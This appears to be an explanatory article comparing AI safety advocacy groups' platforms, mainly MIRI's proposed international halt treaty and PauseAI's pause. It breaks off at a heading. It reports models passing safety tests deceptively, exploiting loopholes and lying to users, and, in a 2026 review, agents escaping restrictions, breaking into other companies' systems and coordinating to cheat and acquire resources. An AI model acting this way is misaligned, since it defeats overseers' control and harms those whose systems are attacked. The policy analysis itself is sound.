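# Policy platforms of AI safety advocacy organizations and the scenarios behind them

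## The organizations and three beliefs that divide them

AI safety advocacy organizations are nonprofits that press governments to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They worry mostly about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence. Staff move between the organizations, and some share philanthropic funders, but their platforms, the policies they publicly ask governments to adopt, have much less in common. Some want a worldwide halt to frontier AI development that could last decades, while others would start by requiring companies to publish safety plans.

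Each platform is based on a scenario, the course of events that the group wants to prevent or manage. Much of the disagreement about scenarios comes from differences in three beliefs: when very capable AI will arrive, how fast it will improve from there, and how hard it is to make safe.

### The organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and outreach nonprofit in Berkeley, California, asks for the most. It wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved the problem of aligning AI with human interests. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a grassroots movement, in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Its international federation, PauseAI Global, wants a pause on the most powerful systems but not a permanent stop. ControlAI, a campaigning and lobbying nonprofit, seeks to prohibit superintelligence and by its own count had briefed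 279 lawmakers by March 2026 (ControlAI 2026). The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, also wants a prohibition. It received a very large grant from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, according to the donor guide *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors*.

The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a verified slowdown. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, presented the plan as a proposal, not a prediction, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The Center for AI Safety is a research nonprofit with a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which treats AI as a national security matter and asks for measures such as secure chips.

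The remaining groups mostly seek incremental measures that let AI development continue, such as disclosure, testing and whistleblower protection. Encode, an advocacy group that Sneha Revanur started in July 2020 while in high school, backs state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* describes the group as a nonprofit, founded in late 2023 by former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, that advocates federal oversight. GovAI is a research institute that studies security threats from general-purpose AI and advises governments and companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a Washington think tank that does similar research, focused on what agencies can put into practice.

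Legal form affects what these organizations publish. In the United States, a 501(c)(3) charity may lobby only within limits, while a 501(c)(4) organization may make lobbying its main activity. MIRI, the AI Futures Project and the Center for AI Safety are 501(c)(3) organizations, and the Action Fund is a 501(c)(4). ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in Britain, and its American branch is a 501(c)(4), according to its *About Us* page. A lobbying group that needs legislators' votes has some reason to keep quiet about beliefs that would put them off, so its publications may be a poorer guide to what its staff expect.

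### Timelines

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating AI research. Two people who expect the same events can give dates years apart because they are using different levels. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) defines timelines as the time until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The AI Futures Project starts with a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

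Such dates rest on fairly simple extrapolation and a lot of judgement. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo guesses that AI already makes engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up factor minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. But Kokotajlo's lower bound for today's speed-up is around 1.04, and from there the same calculation gives almost 45 months, or spring 2030. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead, who also weighs other evidence, gives the milestone only a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030.

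All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. This assumption is useful to advocates because a forecast that already included a government slowdown would not show how much time remains without one.

Short timelines favour measures that governments can take quickly over slow institution-building. Suppose a licensing agency with its own inspectors takes six years to set up, including the statute, budget, hiring and first rules. The agency would open too late if superintelligence arrived in 2029, but would have more than a decade of practice if superintelligence arrived in 2045.

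Short timelines can support different measures, depending on how hard alignment is. Martin and colleagues compare three strategies: regulation combined with defensive technology, a state-led race by the US and its allies, and a global moratorium. If timelines are under five years and alignment is easy, they lean towards the race, because cooperation becomes harder to arrange and a lead becomes more valuable. If timelines are equally short but alignment is very hard, they favor the moratorium.

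Encode has a different answer to the shortage of time. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Revanur conceded that many companies were already writing the safety plans that new state laws require, but argued that the laws' real benefit is regulatory capacity in well-resourced states, which could act quickly if the federal government does not. Whether that works depends on how much capacity those states have when they need it. Still, the argument shows that a group can support a modest law without assuming there is plenty of time.

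### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research help build better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect AI to go from around human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and potentially much less.

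Other factors slow the loop. The AI Futures Project found that its model had omitted the time needed to retrain a system before it benefits from a new algorithm, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. But the model does not include AI speeding up the design and production of chips, which Halstead thinks would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

Takeoff speed matters for policy because a faster takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes. Suppose an inspector discovers in March that a new model conceals its mistakes from testers, and the developer needs six months to correct the training method. In an eight-year takeoff, the correction reaches the next model long before any model is strong enough to resist correction. In a four-month takeoff, superintelligence arrives in July, trained with the faulty method. Anyone who expects a four-month takeoff will therefore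 want limits in place before AI can automate research, while rules that regulators improve after each failure suit an eight-year takeoff.

Beliefs about timelines and takeoff speed are separate, but Martin and colleagues point out that they tend to go together. Given where AI stands today, a long wait for very capable systems implies gradual progress.

### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Opinions on it vary widely. At the easy end of the scale that Martin and colleagues use, current techniques keep working up to superintelligence, and no AI seeks power by accident. At the hard end, any system trained with deep learning acquires power-seeking goals once it becomes superhuman, whatever precautions its developers take.

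A developer might run a thousand safety tests on a model and see good behaviour in every one. If alignment is easy, that is decent evidence of how the model will behave in use, and a law requiring such tests does much to keep people safe. If alignment is hard, the model may be behaving well because good behaviour gets it through the tests. A perfect score is then equally consistent with a safe model and a deceptive one, so the law would also need some way to understand the model's goals, or to stop the project even if the model has passed every test.

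Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take this further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. They argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so success with the first is little evidence of success with the second. They compare relying on such tests to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. In his review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that they never make clear why the two kinds of system should differ so sharply. If capability rises in small steps, developers can use each generation to help make the next one safe, and the method may remain useful.

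This is probably the most important crux between supporters of a halt and supporters of something milder, and it is only partly about alignment. Kraus's reply depends on a takeoff without a sudden jump, and on near-future systems that are both useful for alignment research and safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any AI could be both, at least if it has to find the solution by itself. Kraus claims only that the possibility of such systems is hard to rule out.

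On long enough timelines (they have in mind twenty years or more), however, Martin and colleagues prefer regulation and cooperation at every level of difficulty, because researchers would have time to understand the problem. Their comparison assumes a reader who starts out indifferent between the three strategies, and they admit that hardly anyone is.

### Other dangers and political limits

That partiality comes partly from disagreement over which dangers count. Barnett and Scher rate several possible futures on four dangers: loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems; misuse, for instance to make biological weapons; war between great powers; and the lock-in of a bad regime. They rate the risk of misuse as low under both a global halt and an American government race to superintelligence, because both keep powerful systems out of most people's hands. They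 rate the risks of loss of control and war as low under the halt but high under the race. Someone who worried only about misuse could accept all these ratings and have no reason to prefer the halt.

Concern about concentrated power leads to proposals that someone thinking only about alignment would be unlikely to make. Revanur, for example, worries that the executive branch will understand AI's capabilities long before Congress and the courts do, and wants those two branches to adopt AI faster to restore the balance.

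Advocates also disagree about what is politically achievable. Martin and colleagues judged in December 2024 that a global moratorium was the hardest of their three strategies to enact, though they noted partial precedents in the control of nuclear and chemical weapons and better ones in human cloning. PauseAI considers a movement for a global pause tractable and "probably decisive". Barnett and Scher want a halt but see too little political will for one now, so they mainly ask governments to build the means to stop AI development and keep that option open.

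Those means begin with a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer may use to train a model without triggering a ban or some legal duty. A developer running 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That training run would exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ but not one of 10²⁶. Anyone who knows the hardware can do this calculation before training starts, which makes the threshold attractive. But better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year.

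Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Barnett and Scher list satellite imagery, international inspections and mechanisms built into chips. All of these are easier while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are difficult to hide. They warn that this could change. Verification also has to be fast, because inspectors who need six months to notice a violation are of little use if a country could build a dangerous system within three months of breaking the agreement.

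Domestic campaigners in the United States face a different obstacle, preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress could override the AI safety laws of California and New York and set a stricter national standard, a weaker one, or none. Encode has fought such proposals because they would override laws it helped to pass, whether or not the federal replacement was better.

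### Stated, personal and inferred beliefs

Organizations are much clearer about what they want than about what they expect to happen, so it matters where the evidence for a belief comes from. A belief is stated if the organization has published it, personal if only its leaders have voiced it, and inferred if an outside author deduces it from the organization's demands.

MIRI states on its website that human extinction is the default outcome of building superintelligence. Barnett and Scher have also published their expectation that takeoff will last less than a decade, but they say they speak for their team and not for MIRI as a whole. The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts under the names of individual forecasters, who disagree, so no single date represents the organization's view. Revanur's remark that Encode is "working against the clock" expresses a personal belief.

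Inferring a group's beliefs from its policy demands can lead to circular reasoning. For example, an observer might conclude that a group asking only for disclosure rules expects slow progress, because nobody who feared superintelligence by 2029 would settle for disclosure. If the observer then uses that belief to explain the modest demand, nothing could refute the explanation, because the demand was the only evidence for the belief.

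Inferring an organization's beliefs from its platform can go badly wrong, as Encode shows. Its state laws suggest that it expects to have decades, yet Revanur told Qureshi that the president elected in 2028 might be in office during an intelligence explosion. Revanur also allowed for longer timelines, but an observer judging from the laws alone would have missed the urgency. An inferred belief can suggest what a platform might be for, but it isn't evidence that beliefs shape platforms. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of whether beliefs shaped the platform of a group like the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which introduces itself with four policy priorities and no forecast.

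## Machine Intelligence Research Institute: an international halt

MIRI began in 2000 and for most of its history did technical research on AI alignment. By 2022 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that such research would succeed in time. As Kraus recounts, he published an ostensible April Fool's Day post announcing that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". In mid-2023 MIRI began shifting towards policy and public communication, and it now campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development.

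In its year-end fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described two teams working toward an international halt, one that alerts the public and one that helps policymakers respond. The communications team's main project has been the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Technical Governance Team has written a research agenda and a draft of the treaty it wants governments to sign.

### The argument for stopping

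The book, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its thesis is that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone will die.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reasoning for a halt. Modern AI models get their behaviour from an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights or edit the weights to give it different goals, yet training produces systems that are increasingly good at pursuing goals. A sufficiently capable system whose goals did not include human survival might kill people to stop them from building rival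 AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and nobody would then be able to correct the mistake.

Scher and colleagues argue that developers are far from solving this, citing easier problems that were still unsolved in 2025. Users could trick models into producing material that the developers had tried to block, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users. These failures show that developers lack reliable control over current models. They do not establish whether the same faults would be fatal in a superintelligence, and Kraus disagrees with the book on that question.

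MIRI is much less definite about dates. *The Problem* (2024) says the institute would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. The case for a halt therefore needs only the view that nobody can safely rule out short timelines, rather than a confident forecast of them.

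### Four possible futures

Barnett and Scher's May 2025 research agenda compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In their preferred scenario, "off switch and halt", governments build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, and later use them for a halt that could last decades. In a "US national project", the US government takes charge of development and races to build superintelligence before any rival. Under "light touch", companies continue to make the main decisions, as they do now. Under "threat of sabotage", great powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to attack any project that goes too far.

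Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each as follows:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI rejects the national project because too many difficult things have to go right. The United States would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid war with frightened rivals, control an AI that was helping to improve itself, and turn its technical advantage into lasting power. If each of these five independently had an 80 percent chance of success, the plan would work about a third of the time. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, which describes the situation as of April 2026, adds that even an American victory would not last, because the advanced models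 would eventually end up with the power.

Barnett and Scher think Light touch fails because companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments and compete too hard to be careful. Some companies would also release very capable models openly, and terrorists could use them to make biological weapons, which are easier to build than to defend against. Barnett and Scher also doubt that Light touch can last, since governments are unlikely to leave a technology of such military importance to private firms.

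Threat of sabotage can slow development without requiring much trust, but it works only if each country can see its rivals' projects and disable them before they produce a decisive advantage. The main projects would need security that keeps out terrorists but still lets in foreign spies. Countries could make the arrangement more stable by granting each other access for monitoring, but then they would already have built much of an off switch. Without such access, a misjudged attack could start a war.

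Barnett and Scher admit that the halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. They call it "not a complete strategy" because it buys time without settling how to use that time. In April 2026, MIRI held that a global halt was the only sufficient response, and that governments should start with the off switch if a halt wasn't yet politically feasible. An AI disaster might create the will to use the off switch, but MIRI warns that a catastrophe may come without any such disaster first.

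### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that shows what the halt would involve. They offer it as a practical version of the prohibition on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people called for in a public statement in late 2025.

The institute estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. The draft agreement therefore has the two countries lead a coalition that aims to include every other country. They are the first members of its Executive Council, which can act only when its members agree. A technical body runs the agreement from day to day, and each council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits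 immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

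The ban would have prohibited training some models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, many of them available for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those, so the draft lets people keep using them but caps further training of any existing model at 10²³ FLOP.

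**Chips.** To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, and requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be at a declared site open to inspection. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters.

The 16-chip threshold comes from the training limits. An H100 running at half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner of 16 unmonitored chips could therefore do small experiments, but a banned run would be impractical.

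Finding somewhat larger clusters may be the weakest part of the scheme. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect finding them to be quite difficult below 100. But 100 hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. To find such clusters, they would rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, police investigations and whistleblowers. They don't expect a model trained with that much compute to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, so a few missed clusters would be tolerable at first.

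New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Member countries could normally buy chips, but sellers would have to presume that sales to non-members were forbidden, which would give countries a reason to join.

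Inspectors at the declared sites would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. They could install cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared computations to see whether the results matched. Companies could keep offering existing chatbots, but would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Controls inside the chips might eventually replace some of the inspectors, though Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

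**Enforcement and staging.** Against a country that openly tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. Gathering chips into known sites would also help enforcement, because other countries would know what to disable. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the full agreement, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter terms as political will grows.

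### Why the draft bans research

The most unusual clause bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year.

Suppose governments capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP but did not restrict research, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. After five years, a run at the cap would match one that used 3⁵, or 243, times as much computation today. That is 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about sixty times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a prominent model of 2025. Even a run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no permission, would after a little over four years match one that the treaty had banned at the outset.

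The chip limit would have the same problem sooner. To keep ability constant, inspectors would have to cut the limit to a third each year, from 16 chips to about 5, then 2, then 0.6. Within three years a single H100 would exceed it, and eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

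A research ban could help a great deal without stopping all progress. If it cut the improvement to 20 percent a year, the chip limit would take about fifteen years to fall below one chip. But MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, and over twenty years that rate would compound to a 38-fold gain. The ban would have to be very effective for the treaty to last that long on its original terms.

Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery during a halt could leave inspectors little time to adjust, and an entirely different approach to AI might need few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that verification schemes in general face this problem, because more people can break an agreement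 as dangerous abilities come to need less computation.

Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check training runs the treaty allows, looking for unfamiliar methods that would be a sign of forbidden research.

Deciding what the ban should cover is harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how a treaty organization could check compliance but leaves the choice of forbidden topics to others. Some research would be hard to classify because the same discovery, such as how a model stores facts, might make models both easier to inspect and cheaper to train. A broad ban would block some of the safety research that the halt is meant to make time for, while a narrow one would let the threefold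 trend continue through research labeled as something else.

### The beliefs behind the clauses

Most of the draft follows from beliefs it states outright. It cites independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033, and says such systems might then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. This explains why it proposes stopping at or below the current frontier. A treaty organization that needs 120 days just to register the world's chips could do little about a takeoff that lasts four months.

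Scher and colleagues want a long halt because they believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and that the work might take decades. They want the halt to be global because they believe one superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been useful even though four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside it, but they think a superintelligence treaty would fail if even one country built superintelligence outside it.

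MIRI offers a separate argument to readers who find its outlook too pessimistic. It argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments already take strict precautions against dangers, such as those of nuclear power, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. MIRI reports that many experts put the risk at around 10 percent, but a 2023 survey it cites only partly supports this. In that survey, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from AI that outperforms people at everything, so most gave a lower figure. The argument hardly depends on the exact number, though, since a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

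The 10 percent argument supports drastic government action more strongly than it supports a halt lasting decades. Suppose a verified slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would cut the risk from 10 percent to 3, while a halt would cut it to 2 after allowing for secret projects. The choice would then depend on whether reducing the risk by one more percentage point outweighs the downsides of waiting. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could always end it early.

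### Objections

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until AI becomes more dangerous. They say no one can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so governments might act too late. Waiting would also make the treaty harder to enforce, since there would be more chips to find and perhaps secret state facilities. Once a model is dangerous merely to run, limiting training is no longer enough, so inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models. These arguments are strong against postponing all preparation but weaker against building the off switch now and using it later, which Barnett and Scher themselves recommend while a halt lacks support.

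Another objection is that a short pause might be enough because AI could do the alignment research. On this point the treaty proposal is more moderate than the book. It concedes that the plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but considers it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to do research may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be riskier to create. Developers would also need good reason to think the systems were either trustworthy or under control. These are reasons for doubt, but they don't settle Kraus's disagreement with the book over whether any AI could be both useful and safe enough for such work.

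On defensive technology, they argue that some weapons will be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against, and that a single such weapon could be catastrophic. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage for a while. For example, software companies might one day fix every serious flaw in the systems that run power grids, but AI that can find those flaws will probably arrive first. This temporary advantage supports delay, though perhaps only until the flaws are fixed, so the case for a delay of decades still depends on alignment.

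The treaty would also give governments new powers that they could abuse, such as centralising chips and surveilling researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries "far greater" authoritarian risk, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This seems to conflict with the earlier agenda, in which Barnett and Scher gave the halt and light touch the same medium rating for bad lock-in. The two judgements are compatible if light touch soon gives way to a national project, which they rate high. The reply therefore rests partly on a prediction that governments will take over AI development if they don't halt it.

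### How a halt would end

A halt might collapse before anyone decided to lift it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries that can each cheat in secret. If the world's computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other country has less time to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

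These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, but they are far shorter than decades. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by letting the Executive Council cap the annual production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using current AI. That makes the treaty easier to accept but leaves less time to respond if a country breaks it.

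MIRI is less specific about how to end the halt deliberately, and leaves the details open to debate. The conditions it suggests include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. It would also want an internationally monitored project to carry out any further development.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that the criteria for declaring an agreement's purpose achieved matter to countries deciding whether to join, and that writers on such agreements have paid them little attention. Finke examined past agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that set specific criteria of this kind.

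Finke also finds problems with the conditions that MIRI's team suggests. A council of experts could judge the danger fairly accurately, but governments might refuse to be bound by its verdict. The creation of a joint project would be easy to verify, but any country whose participation the treaty required could keep the restrictions in force by staying out. An absence of AI-related incidents might indicate strong misuse controls, but it would be poor evidence that unrestricted development was safe, and anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could stage an incident.

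Finke's own proposal is an agreement that ends after five years. A new organization would spend that time working out conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments still could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

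The two plans differ most when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, the restrictions lapse if governments deadlock, whereas MIRI's draft keeps the halt in place because either the United States or China can veto a higher training limit. Someone who thinks alignment may take thirty years will prefer MIRI's default, because a treaty that expired after five would restart the race before the problem was solved. Someone who expects a solution in three years will worry that one country could delay AI's benefits for reasons unrelated to safety.

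A deeper difficulty with MIRI's first condition is that, during a halt, researchers would build their record of success on models too weak to be dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such a record proves little about superintelligence, even twenty years of good results might not justify lifting the halt, unless researchers also understood why their methods worked and could tell that they would work on superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, the same kind of evidence could justify careful development much sooner, which would weaken the case for such a long halt.

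### One year after the book

On 16 September 2026, the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They note that the book won praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January. In September 2026, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, also signed a letter on AI to the US Senate.

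Yudkowsky and colleagues' review of the year is mostly about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. By March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. In May, agents inside OpenAI began to escape their restrictions and reached the internet, and by July they were breaking into other companies' systems. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They complain that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and that the incidents turned out in August to be much worse than the company's first announcements had implied.

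These events support the book's claim that training can produce systems that pursue things their developers never wanted. They also fit Kraus's more hopeful view, since the agents were not capable enough to do irreversible harm and developers could learn from these failures. But that view depends on developers noticing failures quickly and reporting them honestly, and their record in the summer of 2026 was discouraging on both counts.

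The incidents also expose a gap in the draft treaty, which predates them. It limits the training of new models but lets companies keep running existing ones. If governments adopted it unchanged today, the models behind the break-ins could stay in use. To prevent a repeat, inspectors would need to control how companies run their models, the more invasive kind of oversight that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid by halting development early.

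## PauseAI: a pause on training until safety is shown

PauseAI wants governments to stop companies from training the most powerful AI systems until someone can show that doing so is safe. This is close to the halt MIRI proposes, but PauseAI does not rely on MIRI's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. It argues only that nobody can rule this out or say how much time is left.

### The proposal

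In the newest version of its proposal, dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) calls for a treaty between governments to create an AI Safety Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under the version of 4 February 2025, developers would need such an agency's approval to train any model above a certain size, and again to release it (PauseAI, 2025). PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters.

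A billion-parameter model is small. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone do such a run without permission.

The February 2025 version bans training larger general-purpose models unless the developer can guarantee safety. The ban covers any model that has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It does not apply to narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images. Inspectors would check compliance much as they would under MIRI's draft.

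PauseAI also wants superintelligence to be under democratic control, so safety alone would not end the restrictions. In the April 2026 version, a large enough coalition of countries could veto deployment of even a safe superhuman system, for instance because they objected to its instructions or values. The veto is meant to stop one company or country from using an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

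PauseAI also expects training to keep getting cheaper, until training a potential superintelligence costs a few thousand dollars or less. It therefore wants governments to consider limiting improvements in computer hardware and the publication of more efficient training algorithms. MIRI's draft goes further and bans the research itself. A publication limit would stop a discovery from spreading, but the company that made it could still use it in any training run that the agency allowed.

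### How the wording changed

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released in March 2023. Four months later it asked for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the same limits on parameters and computation and changed only the ability criterion, from exceeding GPT-4 to exceeding 86 percent on MMLU. GPT-4 had scored about 86 percent, so the threshold stayed roughly the same.

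By then companies had released many stronger models without a catastrophe. If PauseAI had believed that the danger began just above GPT-4, those releases would have been evidence against that belief. The new wording suggests that PauseAI instead believes nobody knows where the danger begins, so governments should stop training at the frontier, wherever it is. This is an inference, but it fits the rest of PauseAI's case.

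A training limit set at the current frontier becomes more permissive each year as the frontier advances. A pause at the early 2025 frontier would have prevented the models whose agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, while a pause at today's frontier would leave those models within the limit.

PauseAI is also inconsistent about when the pause should end. The proposal says it should last until people know how to build powerful AI safely and keep it under democratic control. The charter that PauseAI Global adopted in March 2026 asks for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* says development should resume when "provably safe AI becomes possible". Governments could agree on binding standards within a few years, but provably safe AI might never be possible. The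 February 2025 proposal accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it says nobody should ever train powerful AI.

### The argument from precaution

PauseAI's beliefs are mostly about what might happen. On timelines, it sees "a small but realistic chance" that superintelligence is very close. On takeoff, it warns that a new algorithm could cause a sudden jump in ability at any time, as the transformer did. A reader can accept both claims, and that alignment may be unsolvable, and still think superintelligence is probably decades away.

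Given these possibilities, PauseAI justifies an immediate pause with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule of acting on the shortest plausible deadline when the real one is uncertain. For example, suppose a treaty takes four years to negotiate, and superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of arriving within four years and a 50 percent chance of taking more than fifteen. A government that plans for the median date can wait a decade before negotiating, but it then has at least a 10 percent chance of facing superintelligence without a treaty. If it starts now and the median turns out to be right, it delays the benefits by some years.

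PauseAI says society has to balance the risks against the downsides of pausing, and it judges that the chance of catastrophe soon is already large enough to justify a pause. This is weaker than a literal reading of Russell's rule, which would justify almost anything because there is always some tiny chance that the deadline is tomorrow. PauseAI's argument therefore requires a rough probability, though not a confident forecast.

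The case for a pause also assumes that pausing unnecessarily would be less harmful than failing to pause when necessary. Governments can lift an unnecessary pause, but an uncontrollable superintelligence might be irreversible. PauseAI takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a pause could become a taboo on AI. Humanity would then permanently lose AI's benefits, including its help against other dangers. PauseAI's remedy is to state clearly when development should resume, but its own documents give inconsistent conditions.

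### Pausing when a test fails

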